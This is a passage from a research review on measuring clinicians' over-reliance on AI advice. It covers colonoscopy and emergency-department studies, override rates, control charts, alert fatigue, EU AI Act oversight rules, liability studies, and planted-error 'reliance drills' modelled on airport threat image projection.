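| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group's rate after AI differed detectably from its rate before, but this doesn't rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some harm from the AI. The measure also excludes small polyps, so it would not show a decline in finding those.

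Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Relying on AI may make people search less carefully while it is part of their routine, and this effect may wear off once they stop using it. That would be a change of habit rather than a loss of skill. It would still matter to a patient seen on a day without AI, but a hospital could deal with it more easily than with a loss of skill.

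A third study makes even the temporary effect less certain. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve. As in Norway, three years of practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

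*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study's results, raises a different worry. Doctors in the study found large adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The differences are too large to be due to chance, but the study did not assign patients to rooms at random. Invasive cancers are usually easier to see than small adenomas, so differences between the patients seem at least as likely an explanation as distraction.

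In his review, Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study whose design is open to other explanations. That seems right. The result is a good reason to measure unaided performance wherever doctors use AI routinely, but it doesn't establish that AI makes them lose their skills.

### When doctors stop opening the tool

Doctors may use an AI tool less over time, and they can't over-rely on advice they don't look at. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, for four weeks in the emergency department of a large hospital. Yesil (2026) gives the main results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system, and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both. Expert reviewers judged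 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

Use also declined within each shift. The odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28% with every extra hour. If a doctor had a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift, and the effect was constant, the chance would be about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

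Yesil attributes this decline to fatigue, which is plausible, but hours worked are only a rough measure of tiredness. Doctors may also use the system less late in a shift because they have fewer new patients to assess, or because the department is more crowded. The decline over four weeks could reflect the novelty wearing off, or doctors learning when the system was worth opening. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which is some evidence that doctors used it selectively.

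How the tool delivers its advice probably matters too. A colonoscopy system puts marks on the image the doctor is already watching, while an emergency doctor had to open SHAKED. According to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three-quarters of 124 American endoscopists said they used such a system in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies. Half of the endoscopists thought it gave too many false alarms and a quarter worried about over-reliance, but they kept it on.

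### How practice compares with experiments

The effect of fatigue and time pressure on people's reliance on AI may depend on how easily they can get its advice. In the experiment with pathologists, a ten-second countdown slightly increased reliance, whereas emergency doctors used their system less as the hours passed. The pathologists had the AI's estimate on the screen, but the doctors had to make an effort to get their system's advice. Tired people may accept advice that is already in front of them and avoid advice that takes extra work. The emergency study can't test whether tired doctors accept the advice they see, because the usage figures don't show what they did with it after opening it.

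Like the nurses and physicians who judged fictional cases for Choudhury and colleagues, hotline staff could partly tell good advice from bad, but still acted in line with wrong advice at least half the time. We shouldn't compare the exact percentages, since many of the wrongly flagged families may have needed an investigation anyway.

People seem to use AI advice better at work than in the laboratory when they have information of their own, as the hotline staff did, and worse when they have little to gain by disagreeing. Few experiments make participants justify an override to a superior or fear for their careers, and none of the laboratory acceptance rates are as high as the 95% or more in Spain. Some of that gap arises because the Spanish figure includes cases in which the official would have agreed with the score anyway.

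Randomised trials in real clinics can provide some of the evidence missing from ordinary records, because they include a control group of patients whose doctors don't have the AI. The Swedish mammography trial is the strongest example. Sánchez reports that using AI reduced radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%. Between screenings, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer, compared with 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely.

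Researchers have also begun to study language models in live care. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues evaluated one at Penda Health, a Kenyan healthcare provider, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which has several co-authors from OpenAI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan facilities for *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Comparing groups can show whether a tool improves care, but researchers would need a two-step design to see which decisions its wrong advice changed.

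## What can usage records reveal about over-reliance and overload?

Once an AI tool is in daily use, its software can record what people do with each recommendation, at little cost and without interrupting them. These records can show that people's behaviour has changed, but they seldom show why, because most contain neither the person's unaided decision nor the correct answer.

### What the software can record

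Suppose a hospital's mammogram software logs everything a radiologist does between opening a case and filing the report. The table lists the most useful signals and what, other than over-reliance or overload, could explain a change in each.

| Signal | What it helps to measure | Other explanations for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides and the radiologist's reasons | Reliance, and whether people use their authority to refuse | The AI became more or less accurate, or people pick the quickest reason on the menu |
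| Time before accepting a suggestion | Checking and, loosely, load | Easier cases, interruptions |
| Evidence opened, such as earlier scans | Checking | People open files without reading them |
| Edits to the AI's text | Reliance | People change the style and leave the content alone |
| Acceptance at different levels of AI confidence | Whether reliance follows the risk of error | The confidence scores don't match the AI's accuracy |
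| The correct answer, once known | Appropriate reliance | The answer is available only for some kinds of case |

Very short times between seeing a suggestion and accepting it are the most informative. Most people need more than half a minute to read a 150-word explanation, so a radiologist who accepts a suggestion after three seconds hasn't read the explanation that came with it. They may still have examined the image carefully beforehand.

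Comparing how often a radiologist accepts the AI's high-confidence and low-confidence suggestions is useful because the hospital doesn't need to know the correct answer in each new case. Suppose past results show that the AI is right 99% of the time when its confidence is high and 70% of the time when it is low. A radiologist who accepts 95% of its suggestions in both groups isn't accounting for the difference in accuracy. If the screen hides the confidence score and the radiologist still accepts fewer of the low-confidence suggestions, that is some evidence of independent judgement.

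The correct answer often becomes known for only some decisions. When a radiologist accepts an AI's recommendation to biopsy, the laboratory soon reports whether the tissue is cancerous. If the radiologist overrules the AI, nobody takes a sample, and a missed cancer may go undetected for years. The hospital therefore learns much more about the biopsy recommendations radiologists accept than about those they reject.

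Even counting overrides can be difficult. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring companies' AI use from software records, points out that the software has to link a person's later action to an earlier AI output, and that many systems don't store this link. If a radiologist accepts a suggestion on Monday and corrects the report on Tuesday, the log may still show an acceptance.

### What still requires a survey

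Logs can capture part of a person's decision-making authority, such as whether an override needs a supervisor's approval and how often the supervisor refuses. They can also show whether people stay within their role. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, argues that people must be able to tell which decisions are theirs to make, however confidently the AI offers to make them. For example, a nurse who isn't allowed to prescribe oversteps their role by accepting a chatbot's offer to change a patient's dose, even if the new dose is right.

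Logs don't show whether people feel free to disagree or whether their decisions still reflect their own values. A short anonymous survey every month or two could ask how far staff agree with statements such as "I can reject a recommendation without getting into trouble" and "My feedback affects how the tool works". The second statement matters because people can feel free even when their work has little effect. This happened with university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant. A survey can't detect changes in people's values that they haven't noticed themselves.

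For cognitive load, usage logs record the demands on people, such as the number of cases, alerts and interruptions per hour, but not how hard people found the work. Asking one question about mental effort at the end of some sessions would fill much of this gap.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of recommendations that users reject, is the easiest of these signals to calculate and report. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A careful user who rejects only the 50 wrong ones and a careless user who rejects 50 at random both have an override rate of 5%, but the careless user will catch only two or three of the errors.

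A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If an update cuts the AI's errors from 50 to 20, the careful user's override rate falls to 2%. A manager might mistake the drop for complacency, although the user still catches every error. The rate would also fall to 2% if the AI stayed the same and the user began to miss 30 of the 50 errors.

| User | AI errors | Errors caught | Right advice rejected | Override rate |
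|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| Random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 5% |
| Careful, after the update | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Complacent | 50 | 20 | 0 | 2% |

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists two signs that a user accepts AI advice too often, both of which can be checked without knowing what the user would have answered alone. The user may accept advice more often than the AI is right, or accept wrong advice more often than right advice. A user who accepts 95% of advice at random from an AI that is right 95% of the time shows neither sign, because they accept right and wrong advice at the same rate, and that rate equals the AI's accuracy.

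*Adoption Telemetry* reports that researchers on organisations now pair the override rate with override accuracy. If override accuracy means the share of overrides that were justified, it needs a companion that covers the errors people accepted:

Override accuracy = justified overrides ÷ all overrides

Catch rate = AI errors overridden ÷ all AI errors

The random user scores about 5% on both override accuracy and catch rate. The complacent user has an override accuracy of 100%, because all 20 overrides were justified, but a catch rate of only 40%. A hospital that reviewed only the overrides would see nothing wrong. A high catch rate is not enough either, since a user who rejected everything would score 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore requires measuring both whether users catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

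To estimate the catch rate, somebody has to check recommendations that people accepted. A random sample may be enough to find a serious problem. The complacent user accepted 980 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about three errors, with only about a 4% chance of containing none. Small problems are much harder to find. If the user had missed five errors instead of 30, a sample of 100 would more often than not contain none. Planting errors is another way to measure the catch rate.

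Usage records can also make careless use look like success. *Adoption Telemetry* describes groups in which AI completes a lot of work on its own and people review less and less of it. The paper calls this rubber-stamping and warns that it is invisible and makes the tool look good, since the figures show fast, uninterrupted work. But people may also review less because the AI has improved, so a falling review rate is ambiguous in the same way as a falling override rate.

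Publishing a target would make the override rate even less informative. If managers treat a rate below 5% as a sign of complacency, the easiest way for a busy radiologist to comply is to reject a few harmless suggestions.

### Watching for changes with a control chart

The override rate is more useful as a warning that something has changed. It varies from week to week by chance, so the hospital needs a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. Factories have long used control charts for this. A control chart plots a rate over time and raises an alarm when the rate moves outside limits that chance alone would rarely cross.

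Suppose radiologists in one department handle 500 cases a week with the AI and have usually overridden it in 8% of them. The usual limits are three standard deviations (a measure of chance variation, often written as sigma) on either side of the baseline:

Limits = baseline ± 3 × √(baseline × (1 − baseline) ÷ cases)

= 8% ± 3 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 500) = 8% ± 3.6 points

The limits are therefore about 4.4% and 11.6%. The chart raises an alarm if radiologists override the AI 21 times or fewer in a week, or 59 times or more. By chance alone, this would happen about once in seven years. Real departments would have more false alarms because the mix of patients also varies, so a hospital may need to widen the limits to match the variation in its past records.

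The chart detects large changes quickly and small ones slowly. If the true override rate fell to 4%, the chart would have a better than even chance of raising an alarm in the first week. If the rate fell to 6%, the chance would be only about 5% a week. A common remedy is a second rule, such as raising an alarm after eight weeks in a row below the baseline. With a true rate of 6%, this rule would have roughly a three-in-four chance of raising an alarm after the first eight weeks.

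Separate weekly charts for each radiologist would add surveillance but usually include too few cases to detect this kind of complacency. With 50 cases a week and the same baseline, the lower limit would be below zero, so a radiologist who never overrode the AI would not set off the alarm. The lower limit is above zero only with 104 or more cases, which the hospital could reach by combining several weeks.

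An alarm should start an investigation rather than disciplinary action. A sensible order is to rule out the simplest causes first:

1. **The log.** A new screen layout may have moved the override button, or the software may have stopped recording some cases.
2. **The tool.** An update may have changed how often the AI is wrong. Bhagavathula and Williams (2026), in *Making AI Safety Routine*, propose that hospitals keep registries linking each version of a model to its results, which would make this easier to check.
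3. **The cases.** A new clinic may be sending patients who are easier or harder to diagnose.
4. **The decisions.** Experts should review a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations, without knowing what the AI recommended.
5. **The working conditions.** Radiologists may have more cases per hour, or a new rule may have made overrides harder to justify.

If the tool has improved and radiologists still catch its errors, the hospital should set a new baseline. If radiologists are missing errors, the hospital can reduce their caseload, change the screen or retrain them. If the tool has become dangerous, the hospital should stop using it during the investigation. An alarm at the upper limit may be a sign of this, because radiologists may be rejecting more advice that is obviously wrong.

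Different people make these decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects a single output in real time, a system's designers or managers look for problems across many cases, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A control chart shown only to radiologists would have this fault if they could not change the software or their caseload.

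A chart can stay steady even when radiologists' judgement is poor. If they were already accepting most of the AI's errors when the hospital set the baseline, that acceptance rate would count as normal.

### Alert fatigue

Hospitals have monitored overrides of alerts, such as warnings that two drugs may interact, for longer than overrides of other decision support. Clinicians reject most of these alerts. In a 2006 review of drug safety alerts, van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%. People often blame alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop giving alerts enough attention because they receive too many, or too many irrelevant ones. Alert fatigue is a form of under-reliance that overload may cause.

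Despite decades of research, there is no standard way to measure alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for clinicians. Only one review gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts, ten the override rate and ten the acceptance rate. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

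A high override rate doesn't show fatigue if most alerts are irrelevant, because clinicians are then right to dismiss them. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing different kinds of alert. Fatigued clinicians would probably override every kind at a similar rate, and make the most inappropriate overrides with whichever kind was most often relevant. In an earlier study they discuss, override rates varied considerably between kinds. Drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides, but clinicians did not override them most often. Clinicians may have underestimated the danger of interactions, or the explanations in the alerts may have been poor.

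The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If clinicians are tired of alerts, the hospital should show fewer and make them more specific. If they misjudge one kind of danger, the hospital should explain that danger more clearly. Removing alerts in that case could mean that some patients get no warning.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. An appropriate response means acting on a relevant alert or dismissing an irrelevant one. This measure improves on the override rate because it depends on whether clinicians were right. But they say researchers still need to test whether such falls occur alongside overload, distrust or growing indifference to alerts.

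The proposal also has a weakness when few alerts are relevant. Suppose a clinician gets 200 alerts a month, 40 of them relevant, and eventually starts dismissing every alert.

| | At first | After the clinician stops reading alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts acted on | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Irrelevant alerts dismissed | 150 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| Override rate | 77% | 100% |
| Appropriate responses | 93% | 80% |

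The clinician now ignores every relevant alert, but 80% of responses still count as appropriate because ignoring an irrelevant alert is correct. Another 200 irrelevant alerts would raise this figure to 90% without any change in behaviour. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting responses to relevant alerts separately, where the rate of appropriate responses falls from 90% to zero.

Choosing a baseline is difficult too. Ray and colleagues assume that fatigue builds up over time, so the best baseline would come from the first weeks of a new alert system. Clinicians who have dealt with alerts for ten years may already be fatigued when measurement begins. But some clinicians may respond unusually well in the first weeks because the system is new, which would make an ordinary decline look like fatigue.

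### Can sensors detect overload as it happens?

In principle, a hospital could use an eye-tracking camera or a heart-rate monitor to detect when staff are overloaded during a shift and delay less urgent alerts. Published evidence that this works in routine AI decision support is hard to find. The problems these signals have in the laboratory would probably be worse on a ward, where people move around, the light changes and stress has many causes.

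Even a fairly accurate overload sensor would often give false warnings, because overload is uncommon. Suppose clinicians are overloaded for 50 of every 1,000 minutes, and the sensor detects 80% of those minutes but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. It would correctly flag 40 minutes and wrongly flag 95, so only about 30% of its warnings would be right. Displaying each warning on the screen would also add to the clinicians' load.

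The law also limits such monitoring. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that physical states such as fatigue and pain don't count as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover software that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. But the medical and safety exception doesn't extend to general monitoring of stress or burnout. The law firm Freshfields notes that biometric data can include typing patterns, so the ban also applies to employers who use AI to infer frustration from keystrokes.

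Mental effort is hard to classify under these rules. It seems closer to fatigue than to anger or sadness, but a system that detects effort from face or voice could easily detect frustration too. The Future of Privacy Forum says the line between emotions and physical states is thin and may require case-by-case analysis. Asking staff to rate their effort avoids this problem because it uses no biometric data. It also seems likely to give a hospital better information, at least until someone shows that live sensors work.

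### What EU law requires

The AI Act also regulates human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, policing and medicine. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee these systems be able to understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system operates. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Organisations must also keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months.

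Six months is too short a retention period for some of the most important measures. A hospital that deleted its mammogram logs after six months would lose them before many missed cancers were discovered. The system's own logs may also omit what the radiologist did with its output, so a hospital that wants to measure reliance would have to make sure its records include this.

Neither article is in force yet for high-risk systems. Both were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The table shows the current dates.

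| Kind of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the rules start will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports in an October 2026 update that the standards bodies have published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

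Article 14 of the AI Act requires a system to enable people to be aware of automation bias, but a person can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice. The article sets no maximum rate of over-reliance and does not require anyone to measure it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can't control how many cases a hospital gives each radiologist.

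In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommended that organisations monitor how inclined their reviewers are to accept or reject AI output, according to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*. Its audit guidance, *Human review*, warns that human review may be ineffective without a structured process for testing it. Measuring the override rate alone would not be such a test.

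### When disagreeing with AI is legally risky

Doctors may accept advice they disagree with because they fear a lawsuit, much as Spanish officials may follow risk scores to avoid blame. In a study published in June 2025, Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react. They gave more than 1,300 members of the public hypothetical cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality, such as a brain bleed, and the patient was harmed. The table combines figures from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

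| What participants learned about the AI | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |

Ignoring a correct warning from the AI therefore seems to make a radiologist look more negligent than making the same mistake without AI. In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 79% of participants sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer. Telling participants the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

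Because the radiologist was wrong in every case, the study doesn't show how jurors would treat a doctor who rejected wrong advice and protected a patient. But such a doctor is unlikely to be sued. Doctors could therefore be held liable for a wrong override, but may get no reward for a right one.

Bettelheim reported in November 2026 that doctors are likely to order extra scans and tests as a result, to protect themselves. That month, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The study tested jurors, not doctors, so it is unknown how often doctors already give in to AI for legal reasons.

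If doctors follow the AI's advice only to be safe, usage records will exaggerate how much they trust it. For example, the log will count a biopsy that a radiologist ordered as a precaution as an acceptance. Doctors may also give less candid reasons for their overrides if they expect a lawyer to read them.

A hospital could look for signs that doctors defer to the AI out of fear of lawsuits by comparing how often they override its warnings and its all-clears. Fear of lawsuits should mainly discourage doctors from rejecting warnings, whereas general complacency should reduce overrides of both. The hospital could also ask people in an anonymous survey how often they accepted a recommendation they thought was wrong, and why.

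Bettelheim also reports that Bernstein's team found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' legal risk. If the radiologist recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's answer and then reviewed the case again with it, the hospital would also have a record of the unaided decision, which most usage records lack. Finding time to read every case twice would be difficult.

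## Can planted errors and unaided cases test reliance at work?

A hospital can't learn much about over-reliance by waiting for its AI to make mistakes. Suppose a doctor sends patients 100 AI-drafted emails a week, and one draft in 500 contains a dangerous error. The doctor will see about ten of these errors a year, and the hospital may never hear about the ones that reach patients. The problem gets harder as AI improves and errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so very accurate output can cost more to check. To get an answer within months, the hospital has to create its own test cases, by planting errors or finding out what staff decide without the AI.

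### Fictional weapons in airport scanners

Airports have the same problem, because hardly any passengers carry bombs. For more than 20 years, many have used threat image projection (TIP), software that adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025) that these systems typically alter the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags.

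A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. A screener who misses a fictional item sees a message afterwards, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. The main score is the hit rate, the share of fictional items that the screener detected.

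EU rules require extra training for screeners when these scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their results. In the United States, airport security managers must review the scores every month, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO also found that the national database had gaps in every year it examined, because some software was incompatible and airports couldn't upload results automatically. The gaps limited the use of the results to improve training.

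Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how well screeners find real items. They analysed 1.2 million fictional items shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real items in their baggage. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests on average. Screeners with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

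The hit rate was higher than the pass rate in covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of fictional items probably finds fewer real ones. Some fictional items are easy to spot because they look wrong, such as a bomb that appears to pass through the heel of a shoe. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners rated about a third of images as unrealistic. But these faults seem to distort the scores only slightly. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), a later experiment by the same researchers, estimated that removing the most revealing fault, items lying at odd angles to everything around them, would raise the share of missed items from 11.7% to 12.8%.

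A hit rate also doesn't measure false alarms. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some screeners never raised an alarm on bags without a fictional item, while one did so on 19% of them. Some airports measure false alarms for hold baggage by inserting images of whole bags, half of them harmless.

The airport evidence supports planting errors in general, but checking AI advice is a different task. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study used machines without automated explosive detection, so they had no automated result to accept or reject. A high score shows that a screener searches well, but not that they would stop a bag that software had marked as safe.

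### The reliance drill

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar test for AI advice in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an AI tool's output and records whether the user rejects them. Hunter and colleagues compare the drill to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their own employees. Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients.

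1. Choose the error. It should be easy to overlook but serious enough to matter, such as a small mistake that could harm the patient's health. Investigators can edit the draft by hand or instruct the AI to mislead. With such an instruction, GPT-4o mini confidently matched a heart sound to the wrong heart defect, a question it usually got right.
2. Assess the risk. An unannounced drill during normal work is the most realistic kind and also the most dangerous. Email is fairly safe because the software can block sending during a drill and most messages aren't urgent. Doctors could also suspend drills when a patient needs an immediate reply. Some settings, such as nuclear command, are too dangerous for any drill outside a training exercise.
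3. Run the drill. The AI puts a medical error into perhaps one email in a thousand, and the investigators flag any doctor who tries to send it.
4. Check for harm. Investigators correct anything that went wrong, look for signs of anxiety or excessive suspicion of AI, and explain the drill to the doctor.
5. Correct over-reliance. The doctor first gets a warning, and a training course if the problem continues. If many doctors fail, the hospital should change how they work or, in an extreme case, remove the tool.

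Hunter and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. They outlined a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. Published trials of reliance drills in ordinary work are still hard to find.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes real hospital pilots in which clinicians used few of the AI's drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used before sending them. Because a doctor might rewrite the greeting but leave the wrong dose, investigators have to check whether the planted error is still in the final text, not just count attempts to send a flawed draft.

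Choosing good errors is also difficult. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The reviewers found the first set too easily, and better errors often required deleting information, such as how the study had calculated its main measure. A hospital could similarly delete the sentence that tells a patient when to seek urgent help. Unlike adding a false statement, this would test for errors of omission.

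Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant when they follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better alone. A failed drill doesn't prove over-reliance in this sense, because the drill doesn't record what the doctor would have written alone. A doctor who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together would fail a drill about those drugs without relying on the AI. To distinguish such errors from over-reliance, the hospital could give other doctors the same patient's message without a draft and see how many make the same mistake.

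Laboratory results give some idea of what drills might find. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Some defects caused a visible failure, but others passed the automatic checks, and people often missed these while feeling highly confident. Some participants ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

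Participants readily noticed faulty code when the failure was visible. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person said a made-up citation from the AI had prompted them to check more carefully. The interviews did not establish whether such vigilance lasts, so it is unclear how long the effect of a single drill would last. However, *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in recruitment, cites earlier research in which people who met system errors during training checked the system more when they used it later. Drills may therefore be useful both before and after staff start using a tool.

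### How many errors make a reliable score?

Suppose a doctor catches 14 of 20 planted errors, a catch rate of 70%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true catch rates reasonably consistent with this result) is wide, from about 48% to 85%. The doctor may therefore miss about half of such errors or only one in seven. The table shows how the interval narrows with more planted errors, assuming each doctor sends 100 AI-drafted emails a week and one draft in 100 contains a planted error.

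| Who | Time | Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 20 weeks | 20 | 14 | 48–85% |
| One doctor | 50 weeks | 50 | 35 | 56–81% |
| One doctor | 100 weeks | 100 | 70 | 60–78% |
| Ten doctors | 20 weeks | 200 | 140 | 63–76% |

A team score becomes useful within months, whereas an individual doctor's score takes years. The team's interval assumes that the planted errors vary. If all ten doctors are given the same 20 errors, the team score may mostly reflect how hard those errors are.

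Hunter and colleagues suggest planting an error in one email in a thousand, which is far too few to measure anyone's catch rate. At 100 emails a week, a doctor would take almost four years to receive 20 planted errors. Their simplest example also sets a very strict pass mark, since a student must report every mistake to pass. A doctor who catches 90% of errors would have an 88% chance of missing at least one of 20.

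The airport data lead to the same conclusion. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them. In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 fictional items per screener. A standard formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

New reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

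Shortening the test from 93 items to 20 would lower its reliability to about 0.33, meaning that two-thirds of the variation in scores would be chance. Testing guidelines recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when results have consequences for individuals. Reaching that level required between 159 and 324 items, depending on the half-year. The number rose because most screeners became so good at finding the fictional items that their scores hardly differed. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had just seen the same images before. A hospital that reuses its planted errors would have the same problem.

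### Planted errors change how people check

Planting errors makes errors more common, and people find common things more easily. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. They missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the session, where half the images showed cancer. Some of the difference may be because the radiologists knew the session was a study.

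Known cases can also change how people judge the real ones mixed in with them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which appeared in 20% of the images without known answers. Other images had known answers, and participants received feedback on them. When 50% of the images with feedback showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without known answers.

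Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted test cases in a simulated screening task. They found evidence that people's threshold for reporting a tumour changed, but no convincing evidence that people became better at distinguishing tumours from healthy tissue. In signal detection terms, planted cases seem to affect response bias more than sensitivity.

Planted errors that bias radiologists towards rejecting an AI's advice make them reject more good advice as well as bad. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and radiologists catch 50 of the errors while rejecting 2% of the right recommendations. Planting another 200 errors triples the error rate and makes the radiologists more suspicious, so they catch 60 of the real errors. If their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones stays the same, they will also reject about 3.6%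 of the right ones. They catch ten more errors but reject about 160 more right recommendations. That may be worthwhile if a wrong rejection wastes a few minutes and a missed error leads to a death, but not if both lead to a missed cancer.

The extra vigilance will probably also make the catch rate measured in frequent drills higher than the rate in a department without them. A hospital that drills its staff for one month and then stops shouldn't assume the rate will last.

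### Tests without false advice

A hospital can learn a lot about reliance without misleading anyone. The simplest method is to hide the AI's advice in a random sample of cases until the radiologist has recorded a decision. This turns part of everyday work into a two-step study, and the patient still benefits from the AI.

If a department reads 500 cases a week and samples 5% of them, it will collect 25 first decisions a week, or 1,300 a year. If the radiologist and the AI initially disagree in 8% of sampled cases, the department will have about 100 disagreements after a year, enough for a fair estimate of the switch rate. But if the AI is wrong and the radiologist right in only 1% of cases, it will have about 13 such cases, too few to estimate relative self-reliance precisely. The department can therefore use randomly sampled first decisions to measure how much the AI influences people, but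 it will need more time to measure how often the AI misleads them.

Deciding first can also change how people use advice, as it did for the trainee teachers in Yan's experiment. The hospital can check for this by comparing the sampled cases with the others. If final decisions match the AI's in 85% of sampled cases and 92% of the rest, deciding first has probably made radiologists rely on the AI less, and the sample understates their usual reliance.

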